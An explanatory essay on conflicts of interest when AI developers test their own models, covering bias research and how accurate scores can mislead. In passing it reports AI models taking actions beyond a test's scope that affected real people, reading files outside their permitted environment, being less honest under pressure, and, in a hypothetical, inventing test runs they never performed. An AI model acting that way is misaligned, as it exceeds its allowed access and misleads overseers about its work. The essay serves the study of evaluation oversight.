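# Conflicts of interest when AI developers evaluate their own systems

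## What is a structural conflict of interest in AI evaluation?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems run most of the tests that customers, governments and the public use to judge those systems. They also choose the tests, decide what the scores mean and sell the systems. Doctors and accountants would call this a conflict of interest, a term that describes a situation and does not imply dishonesty.

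The U.S. National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which concerns ties between medicine and the drug industry, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or a valid result. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to colleagues. Most are legitimate, and the report explains that policies focus on money mainly because it is easier to measure than the others. By this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never influences anyone, and people may be influenced without noticing.

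The committee argued that it is often impractical to judge a conflict of interest by a person's actual decisions, which is what people accused of one often ask for. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and they often lack the knowledge to judge the decision. Those who have the knowledge may be able to judge it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on several sides. These problems apply fairly well to AI evaluation, since an outsider usually cannot repeat a developer's test on a version of the model that the developer never released.

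A conflict of interest is structural when it comes from a person's role and incentives, regardless of how honest the person is. A rough test is whether the conflict would remain if someone else took over the job. An evaluator who owns shares in the company under examination can remove the conflict by selling them or passing the job to a colleague. But if the company employs the evaluator and earns its money by releasing the systems she evaluates, anyone who replaces her will have the same conflict.

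### From training to release

An evaluation is a planned assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what risk it poses. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses the same tasks and scoring each time, so that people can compare models. Not all evaluations resemble exams. In red teaming, for instance, testers try to get the model to give dangerous help or behave badly.

Developers report the results in two main kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a model and describes the model's tests and their results. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose. At Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, the risk report covers all the company's models and is published on its own schedule.

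Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it in more than 200 pages. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, is the same model with stricter safeguards. One of the outside testers was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

| Step | Anthropic's part | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|
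| Training | Trains the model and saves "snapshots" of it along the way | Crowd workers compare outputs and try to provoke failures |
| Choosing the tests | Sets the danger thresholds, selects the tests and picks the version to test | Specialist organisations help to build some tests |
| Running them | Runs the majority in-house | METR, expert red-teamers and others run some |
| Interpreting the results | Decides whether the model crosses a threshold | Supply findings and opinions |
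| Deciding on release | Decides | Supply input |
| Publishing | Writes the system card and may edit METR's summary | METR drafts its summary and signs off the final text |

Anthropic holds the deciding part in every row. How much that matters varies from step to step.

Anthropic sets the thresholds for evaluating its own models. It wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines which capabilities are dangerous enough to need special protection, and it also sets the thresholds for individual tests. On two long virology tasks, for example, it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic also chooses which version of the model to test. For much of the biological testing, it used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Using that version tends to produce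 more worrying scores, which goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, but the choice was still left to the company.

Outsiders are most visible in running the tests, but they often work from the developer's material. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access.

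Developers have the most discretion when they interpret results. In one evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured how well the model could run an automated influence campaign. The helpful-only variant scored within the range that the company associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them) and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are reasonable, but Anthropic had set the threshold itself and judged the result inconclusive after seeing the score.

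Other judgments in the same card went the opposite way. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having the lower of two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, though it was not fully confident of this. It also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Outside testers do not necessarily check such determinations. METR (2026) stated in its summary on a sister model, Claude Opus 5.5, that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

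The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, described the whole step more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the next model's card: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thought that most of the resulting decisions were good and agreed that the model fell short of the higher biological threshold, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it. A judge with a stake in the result has more discretion when nobody has tied the threshold to a number in advance.

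The company also decides whether to release a model, and its stake in the outcome does not dictate that decision. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but still published its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic removes some passages from its public risk documents. In the one on Mythos Preview, it promised to show the removed text to some external reviewers and its own Stress-Testing Team, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a real check, although Anthropic chooses the reviewers.

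It is harder to tell whether the same *team* does several of these jobs, because Anthropic writes "we" throughout when describing how it picks versions, runs tests and reaches determinations. The Stress-Testing Team is evidence of some division of labour. But the Mythos 5.1 card's chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment", in which the examiner and the examined overlap almost completely.

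### Who counts as an outsider

In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. In a second-party evaluation, the developer hires an outsider to test it, and in a third-party evaluation, the outsider does not work for the developer. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, the researcher Shayne Longpre (2025) said that in-house teams have expertise and deeper access, while third parties are numerous, varied and the most independent. Anyone can be a third party, including a journalist, a doctor or a well-intentioned hacker. Longpre regarded the three types of evaluation as complementary.

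Part of the case for outside evaluation is unrelated to conflicts of interest. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in their systems, particularly when people use them in settings the developers never contemplated. Even an in-house team with no conflict of interest would miss some flaws, because a small team cannot anticipate every way people will use a system. So the fact that an outsider found a flaw first is, by itself, only weak evidence of bias.

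The labels also fit real evaluators loosely. Longpre classed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, as a second party, but it is a third party if the definition depends on whom the evaluator works for. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without pay, which also makes it a third party, yet it relied on Anthropic for access and Anthropic could edit its summary. The person who runs a test may also not be the person who wrote it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, name conflicts of interest as a key challenge when AI companies assess their own models, and add that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred. For example, Anthropic developed its virology tasks with three outside organisations and then used them on its own model. Asking who pays for an evaluation, who grants access and who controls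 the text is more informative than asking which party it belongs to.

### Five threats to independence

Accountants have more precise terms for this. The National Academies observed that the American accountants' code did not use the term "conflict of interest" and referred instead to threats to independence and objectivity. The international code sorts such threats into five categories. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics 2026* (2026), the version for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reproduces them. The code binds only accountants, but each category has a recognisable counterpart in AI.

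A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence judgement. When Anthropic launched its 5.2 models in November 2026, its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), gave the price as $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. If the company's own evaluators had found a model too dangerous to sell, Anthropic would have earned nothing from selling it.

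The same announcement illustrates the advocacy threat, the risk that someone will promote an employer's position to the point of losing objectivity. Anthropic told customers that during prerelease testing the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Evidence about the models' dangers also comes from prerelease testing, and the company writes both the marketing claims and the warnings.

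Accountants say a self-review threat arises when people must judge their own earlier work or that of a colleague in the same firm. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's own Alignment team investigated what this revealed about the model and published the results in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The threat exists even if nobody on that team helped train Mythos 5, because their colleagues did. An independent report came out alongside Anthropic's, which is the sort of safeguard an accountant would look for.

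Familiarity can bias outside evaluators as well as staff, because a long or close relationship may make an evaluator too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, and by the time it published its summary on Mythos 5.2 in November (METR, 2026), it had completed four prerelease evaluations of Claude models in five months. The summaries do not read as indulgent. In the first, for example, METR admitted that its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Repeated dealings create the risk, but whether METR has become too accepting has to be judged from its findings.

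The last category is intimidation, in which actual or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. The closest example here is contractual. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of their review for METR or redact material from it. They also reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, that they changed none of their conclusions, and that they expected different terms in future. There is therefore no sign of pressure in this case. But an author who knows that the company under review can stop publication may write a milder first draft, and a statement about later redactions would not reveal this.

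Under the code, an accountant who faces an unacceptable threat can remove the circumstance that creates it, apply safeguards, or decline the work. A developer's in-house team can, in practice, only apply safeguards. The threat comes from its members being employees, which they must be to work in-house, and hardly anyone wants developers to stop testing their own models.

### Lying, stake and closeness

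Critics of self-evaluation often conflate three problems: lying, bias from a stake and bias from closeness. An evaluator who lies knows the result and reports a different one. An evaluator with a stake would benefit from one answer and leans towards it wherever the evidence is ambiguous. Bias from closeness can occur even when the evaluator has nothing to gain. People who built a system, use it daily or know its makers have absorbed ideas about how it works and what it is for, and those ideas influence what they think to test.

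The influence-campaign test shows how lying, having a stake in the result, and being close to the model differ. To lie, Anthropic would have had to hide or alter the score, but it disclosed that the score fell in the threshold range. A stake would lead staff to apply a double standard. They would dwell on the fact that the targets were simulated because the score was unwelcome, but would have overlooked the same weakness if the score had been low. Closeness would affect the test earlier, when the designers were thinking of campaigns to test. They would leave out those that their experience of the model gave them no reason to imagine. Nothing public shows that either bias affected this test, but the published result would look the same if one had.

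Stake and closeness usually occur together, but an evaluator can have one without the other. An engineer who resigns and sells all her shares loses most of her stake but is still close to the system, while an investor who has never used the model has only a stake. The difference matters for remedies. Checking a developer's figures will catch a lie but miss both biases, and having someone else pay the evaluator doesn't make her any less close to the system.

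The claim to be tested is that a developer's stake in the results and its closeness to the system can each lead it to give a partial picture from accurate results, without anyone lying. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim in experiments, and auditors have long experience of the rest. The claim would be weakened if outsiders who examined the same systems regularly reached the developers' conclusions, or if closeness exposed more faults than it hid.

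A developer can be candid and still have a structural conflict of interest. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw to read files beyond its permitted environment. A company intent on deceit would probably have left both out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company's August 2026 report for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, and was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot verify that presumption by checking only what Anthropic published.

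## Why does closeness to a system distort honest judgement?

Honest people can misjudge a system they know well for at least four reasons. They may have a stake in the answer, or have made earlier choices that a bad result would make look bad. They may know the material so well that they no longer notice parts of it, and they may like or depend on the people who built the system. An engineer at an AI company often has all four problems, since she may own shares, have designed part of the model, read its output every day and sit next to the team that trained it. Psychologists can separate some of these influences in experiments, though imperfectly.

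### A stake in the result

Much of the evidence on how having a stake affects judgement comes from mock lawsuits. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed a series they had run with colleagues. Two people read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One plays the motorcyclist, who is suing for $100,000, and the other plays the driver. Both know that they have the same material and that a real judge has used it to set an award. Each guesses the award, with a reward for coming close. They then have half an hour to settle while legal fees reduce the money available.

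On average, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants', even though exaggerating could only lose them the reward. Pairs who disagreed more were also less likely to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version of the experiment with 49 pairs of MBA students. The two guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not.

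Stubbornness could also explain that correlation, since stubborn people may both guess in their own favour and refuse to settle. So the researchers changed when participants learned their side, in a design described in the economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Half learned it before reading the case, and half learned it only after reading the case and making their guesses. The second group's guesses were less biased, as expected, because people who don't yet have a side cannot guess in its favour. But more of its pairs also settled. Everyone had a side and the same money at stake by the time they negotiated, so the difference must have come from how they had read the file.

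The effect may be smaller than it first looked. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, and again fewer pairs settled when they knew their side before reading. But the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which measures how far the new data should shift belief between rival explanations, favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful. That seems generous, because the direction held up but the size is unsettled. If the effect is real, it should worry us about an AI developer's staff, who always know whose side they are on before the first test runs.

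Professional auditors also favour the companies that hire them, though the effect was modest in the one experiment here that tested them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five cases that accounting standards did not settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. Their own valuations also differed in the expected direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The eight-point gap in approvals is small, but the client was imaginary, and the auditors had just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", which ought to have put them on their guard.

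The same researchers then tested whether money was the cause. They recruited 112 people in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent advising each. The agents also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents worked on commission, some hoped for future business from the client and some received a flat $9, but the researchers found no significant difference in bias between the pay schemes. The experiment shows that people can come to believe a client's view even when they aren't paid to, but it doesn't show that money is harmless, because with only 56 agents spread over six conditions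 it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Forensic psychology is a closer match to AI evaluation, because its experts score people on standard instruments. Real court cases cannot settle whether the hiring side changes the scores, because lawyers look for experts who they think will support them (Association for Psychological Science, *Predicting Sexual Crime*). To get round this, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*). Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores on two well-researched instruments. According to the website Big Think, every expert scored the same four files, which came from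 real past cases. I would give this study more weight than the mock lawsuits, if only because the participants were professionals who thought the work was real.

Being assigned a side can bias people's judgement even without a client or a fee. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. The students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or sit as judges. Afterwards, over 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with under 20% of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. Most of the students had learned their role no more than about 40 minutes earlier.

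Spamann pointed out that when two randomly chosen groups disagree, such results show that at least one is wrong, but not which one. The difficulty is greater with AI, because a developer's report has no randomly chosen opponent, so there is no disagreement to measure.

### Commitment to earlier choices

Spamann preferred the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the bias persists after the role has ended, when there is no longer any motive to slant the answer. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, had found this with mock prosecutors and defence lawyers. After the role had ended, they asked participants to predict the court's ruling and offered 100 euros for accuracy, but the bias remained. Their explanation is that people reach a verdict by fitting the evidence into a consistent account. As one conclusion starts to seem stronger, people play down the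 facts that do not fit it, and the case ends up looking clearer than it was.

Carlson and Russo found that people with no side to defend also tended to read new evidence as favouring whichever side they were already leaning towards. In their experiments, as described by Newswise, 126 students judged a mock civil case and 122 a criminal one, after watching a court video that warned them against hasty conclusions. The students marked which party each piece of evidence favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards.

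People are more inclined to stand by an earlier choice when they made it themselves. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to invest a company's research money in one of two divisions. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice. Both groups saw the same bad results, so the difference in funding came from having made the decision.

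An engineer who chose a model's training method is also judging her own choice when she evaluates the model. If the model scores badly on honesty, she can conclude that her method failed or that the test was badly built, and she knows enough about tests to find something wrong with this one. The flaw she finds may be real, but she would not have looked for it after a good score.

### Familiarity with the material

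Familiarity could mislead even someone with no financial interest, no side to defend and no earlier decision to justify. Suppose an engineer works on a coding model that sometimes reports running tests that it has not run, and she has seen this happen several hundred times.

The engineer now has a theory that the coding model invents test runs in long sessions, so she tests long sessions. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, in which people try the cases where they expect their theory to succeed. In 1960 Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. A typical student guessed that the numbers went up by two, tried 8, 10, 12, heard that it fitted and became more confident. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this way of testing is often sensible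 but can fail when the true rule is broader than the guess. If the model also invents test runs in short sessions, every failure the engineer finds in a long one will still support her theory. Once she has fixed the problem in long sessions, her tests will find no failures, even though the model still invents test runs in short ones.

The engineer may also read less closely than she thinks. People miss errors when proofreading their own writing because they see what they meant to write instead of the words on the page. After several hundred transcripts, she can recognise the usual failure from a line or two. If a transcript contains an invented test run and, further down, a deleted file, she may label it "invented test run" and move on. Ambiguities in her own instructions are even harder for her to spot, because she knows what she meant.

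The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets failed on a cold morning. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these rings, and that the design did not allow for such damage. They examined the damage, worked out why the joint had held and judged the risk acceptable. That judgement became the baseline for the next flight, so later damage seemed normal. Vaughan had expected to find that managers had broken rules, but she found that people had largely followed them. She called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance.

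The engineer's attitude to the invented test runs can change in the same way. She files a bug report about the first one and calls a meeting. By the fiftieth, her team has a nickname for the problem and an agreed explanation, and by the three-hundredth she only checks whether it has become more frequent since last month. If someone then asks what is alarming about the model, she may not think to mention the invented runs, though an outsider seeing one for the first time probably would.

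Vaughan wrote about one disaster, knowing how it ended, and people accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone. Her account also complicates the case against closeness, because the people who argued against the launch the night before included the contractor's engineers who knew the joint best.

Still, knowing more does not necessarily make people fairer. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports simulated negotiations in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Background information about the dispute made each side's idea of a fair outcome more self-serving, perhaps because partisans with more facts have more to choose from in supporting their side. The participants had sides, so the experiment shows how information can worsen an existing bias, but not what familiarity does to a neutral person.

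### Ties to colleagues

In a classic 1954 study of loyalty, described by Babcock and colleagues, Hastorf and Cantril asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to watch a contentious football game between their universities and count the infractions. Each university's students counted fewer infractions by their own team than the other university's students did, even though they were only watching and had no money on the result.

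Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tried to measure how much a personal relationship adds to the bias. They repeated the buyer-and-seller experiment with another 112 people and paid every agent the same flat fee. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client but exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes talking with the client about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and getting acquainted made no significant difference. Agents who never met their client favoured the client's interest by $1.4 million on average, against $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference could have been due to chance. The experiment doesn't show how real friendships affect judgement, because a few minutes of small talk is very different from years of working together.

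Having to answer to people may distort judgement more than liking them does. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) draws on accountability research suggesting that people who must justify a judgement to an audience whose wishes they know drift towards those wishes. Once they have decided, they look for reasons to support the decision. They think more self-critically when they respect the audience and cannot easily guess its views. An evaluator at an AI company can usually guess that her colleagues hope to release the model. Outside evaluators may face a similar audience, since AI companies largely control who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

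### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues combined several of these influences in a theory called moral seduction. They wanted to explain, among other things, how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They argued that most professionals never decide to be corrupt, but that the pressures on them build up gradually and they do not notice how far their conclusions have moved.

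They imagined an auditor who, in the first year, accepts an accounting practice that barely stays within the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor allows it because objecting would mean having to explain the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are covering it up together.

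Vaughan's engineers had come to see the damage as normal, whereas this auditor has a past approval to protect. The auditor would also lose income immediately and disappoint daily colleagues by objecting, while staying quiet carries only some chance of disgrace later. People who face a certain loss often prefer to gamble. AI evaluators might go through these steps faster than auditors do. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, less than three months after Claude Mythos 5.1, so someone who let a questionable result through in one release could soon have to defend it in the next.

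If the theory is right and the bias is unconscious, punishing liars will do little to reduce it, because an auditor who sincerely believes that the accounts are sound doesn't think he is doing anything wrong. Unconscious bias is also harder to investigate. At hearings in 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for a memo or email that would prove deliberate corruption, which an unconsciously biased auditor would never have written. The accounting industry answered that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit.

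The four-year sequence is a hypothesis that an hour-long experiment cannot test. Its last year is plain fraud, and the experiments give no example of honest bias turning into fraud. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also suspected that auditors are especially vulnerable to bias because they only approve or reject someone else's figures, and people accept a biased proposal more readily than they make one. The later experiment with 139 auditors tested this by having some make their own valuation before judging the company's accounts and others afterwards, but the order made no significant difference.

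### Why people see the bias in others

Professionals tend to reject this account of themselves. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' institute, told the Commission in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have been sincere. When people ask themselves whether they are biased, they remember weighing the evidence and find no wish to cheat. They can't look into other people's minds, so they judge others by their interests and conclusions. Psychologists call this difference the bias blind spot. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) says it is partly why warnings and appeals to fairness do so little.

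When Babcock and Loewenstein told mock litigants about the bias, it stayed as large as before. The litigants expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded a random half of the students in two semesters that they should now answer as a neutral observer, but this had no detectable effect. Murrie and Boccaccini sent the forensic experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see the problem in themselves. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, described the profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

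Some people notice their bias but underestimate its size. In the first buyer-and-seller experiment, agents rated their role's influence on their private valuation at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Yet buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by only about $0.1 million, when these were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the repeat, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. So even a sincere assurance from an evaluator that she has allowed for her bias is weak evidence that she has.

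Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help in one experiment. Babcock and colleagues gave this instruction to about half of their MBA students before they guessed the award. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in this group and $21,783 in the other, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. Apparently the students could recognise the contrary evidence when asked to look for it. Stark and Milyavsky tried the same prompt on 468 law students at 12 schools and reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their opinions about a fair settlement. Other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases and found no improvement. They suspected that lawyers with more invested in the outcome were harder to influence.

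### How far the experiments reach

The finding that people lean towards a side they were randomly assigned has held up well. Spamann found it across six semesters at two law schools. Eigen and Listokin had already found it among students at the end of moot-court competitions, after a median of more than 30 hours' work on the case. But these students were playing advocates, whose job is to take sides, while an evaluator's job is to be neutral. The auditors and forensic experts are a better comparison, but there are far fewer experiments on them. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reviewed the litigation research and concluded that experience generally does not remove the bias. Practising lawyers make predictions that favour their own side, but they also choose their cases, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the role.

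The researchers also picked questions without clear answers. An evaluator's leanings can do little to change the score when a model either solves a task or does not. They are more likely to affect which task she chooses or how she explains the score.

The evidence about closeness itself is weaker. In the main experiments on roles, both sides had the same material, so a difference in familiarity cannot explain the gap between them. This also means the experiments cannot show how years of daily work with a system would affect judgement. In Spamann's data, the bias was larger among students who received their roles about half an hour or less before the argument than among those in one semester who received them five days ahead. The two groups also had different reading, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no support to the idea that bias simply grows with exposure.

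The evidence that familiarity distorts judgement therefore comes mostly from number puzzles, proofreading and the history of one shuttle, whereas repeated experiments support the claim that taking sides does. An engineer who is moved to an unfamiliar model may notice more, but she still works for the company that wants to release it. If she responds as Spamann's students did, she could begin to favour the company's position within an hour.

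## How can accurate results add up to a misleading picture?

An evaluator who hopes for a good result can usually get one without changing any scores, because her team chooses what to test, how to test it, and which results to publish. She can bias any of these choices without knowing it, and a reader who checks the published figures will still find them correct.

### Seven choices behind one score

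| Choice | Two options that an honest team might consider |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | A well-known test that rivals also use, or a newer one closer to the product |
| Metric | The share of tasks the model completes, or partial credit for each step |
| Prompt | The benchmark's standard instruction, or the wording that worked best in development |
| Number of attempts | One try at each task, or several |
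| Grader | Human experts, or another AI model |
| Scope | Every task, or only those that resemble the product's intended use |
| Publication | Every result, or the ones that seem informative |

If an evaluation involves seven choices with two options each, a team could evaluate the same model in 128 ways. The team could defend any of them, and they will not all give the same score.

The number of attempts alone can change a score a lot. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check the agent's repair. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single try. The same agent scores 52.9% if a problem counts as solved when at least one of five tries works, and 15.5% if all five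 must work.

Which figure matters depends on the customer. A programmer who reads every proposed repair can discard four bad ones, but a company that leaves the agent unattended needs it to be right each time. If a developer published only the 52.9%, the figure would be accurate, but the company would not know how reliable the agent is. Reporting only a model's best run can mislead in the same way. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the best runs of two models, Opus and Qwen, both scored 0.80, but Qwen did not reliably repeat its result.

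Researchers call it selective reporting when a team publishes only some of its results and knows how they came out when it chooses them. The team may have good reasons for each choice, but knowing the outcomes gives it a motive to favor some good reasons over others.

### The best of several tries

Suppose a team tests a model that performs equally well with several prompts, and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true score plus a random error that averages zero. The published score will be too high on average, because choosing the highest score means choosing the one with the highest error.

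With two prompts, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. That average is right in the long run, so the average excess is half the average gap. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, the difference between them is also normal, with standard deviation √2 × s. Its average size, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times that standard deviation, which equals 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. The average excess is half of this, about 0.56s.

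For larger numbers of prompts, it is easier to use a computer. If F(x) is the chance that one error falls below x, the chance that all n errors do is F(x)ⁿ. This gives the distribution of the highest error, which averages 1.16s for five prompts and 1.54s for ten. The last column below assumes a true score of 80% and an s of 1.5 percentage points.

| Prompts tried | Average excess of the best score | Average published score |
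|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 80.8% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 81.7% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 82.3% |

When a team tries several prompts and keeps the best score, most of the inflation comes from the first few tries. Trying two prompts already inflates the score more than a third as much as trying ten, so a team can mislead itself without searching very hard.

A standard deviation s of 1.5 points is realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times without changing anything, and the standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 1.8 points. One agent averaged 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Its best run scored 26.4%, close to the 26.1% the formula predicts. The noise persisted even at "temperature zero", a setting that in theory removes randomness from a model's output. They therefore warn that an announced improvement of two or three points may not be real.

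Prompts tested on the same questions share some of their luck, so s in the formula should include only the part that differs between them. The prompts may also differ in quality, in which case some of the excess is real. If the true differences between ten prompts are as widely spread as the noise, the best score will be about 3.3 points above the average prompt's true score, and on average half of that gap will be improvement and half luck. The developer can find out how much is luck by running the winning prompt again and publishing the second score, because the new error wasn't selected for being high.

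Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much the choice of prompt affects the scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. They tested six models on 11 datasets, using about 40 sensible prompts per dataset written by other AI models, and compared the results with the single score on a public leaderboard. Most models' leaderboard scores were above the median for the prompts. Some were well below it, especially for the BGE family, whose standard prompts seem to have understated its performance on several tasks.

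One BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and its rivals kept their standard ones. When the favored model had its best prompts and its rivals had their worst, any of the six models could come first, including the one that had been last. Contributors to a public leaderboard can't choose their rivals' prompts, but a company that writes its own comparison table can.

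None of this requires bad intent, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen acknowledge. A developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. A model that learned from one style of instruction may also do better with that style, and its developer would be right to recommend that style to customers. The six models were also small, so the results may not apply to large chatbots. Still, a customer who writes her own prompt will probably get results closer to those of the median prompt than to those of the best one.

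### Private tests on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused large developers of picking the best of many tries on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Between January and March 2025, some companies tested several unreleased versions of their models at once, and they did not have to publish the scores of versions they didn't release. Meta tested 27 shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Singh and colleagues found no unreleased versions from academic laboratories.

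Researchers entered the same model twice on a leaderboard under different names. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct. Each rating had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But the reply hardly answers the criticism, because a developer who enters many versions and keeps the best benefits from this noise.

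LMArena had a stronger objection about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The formula supports this objection, since the excess is proportional to the spread, s, and can't be calculated until someone has measured s. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

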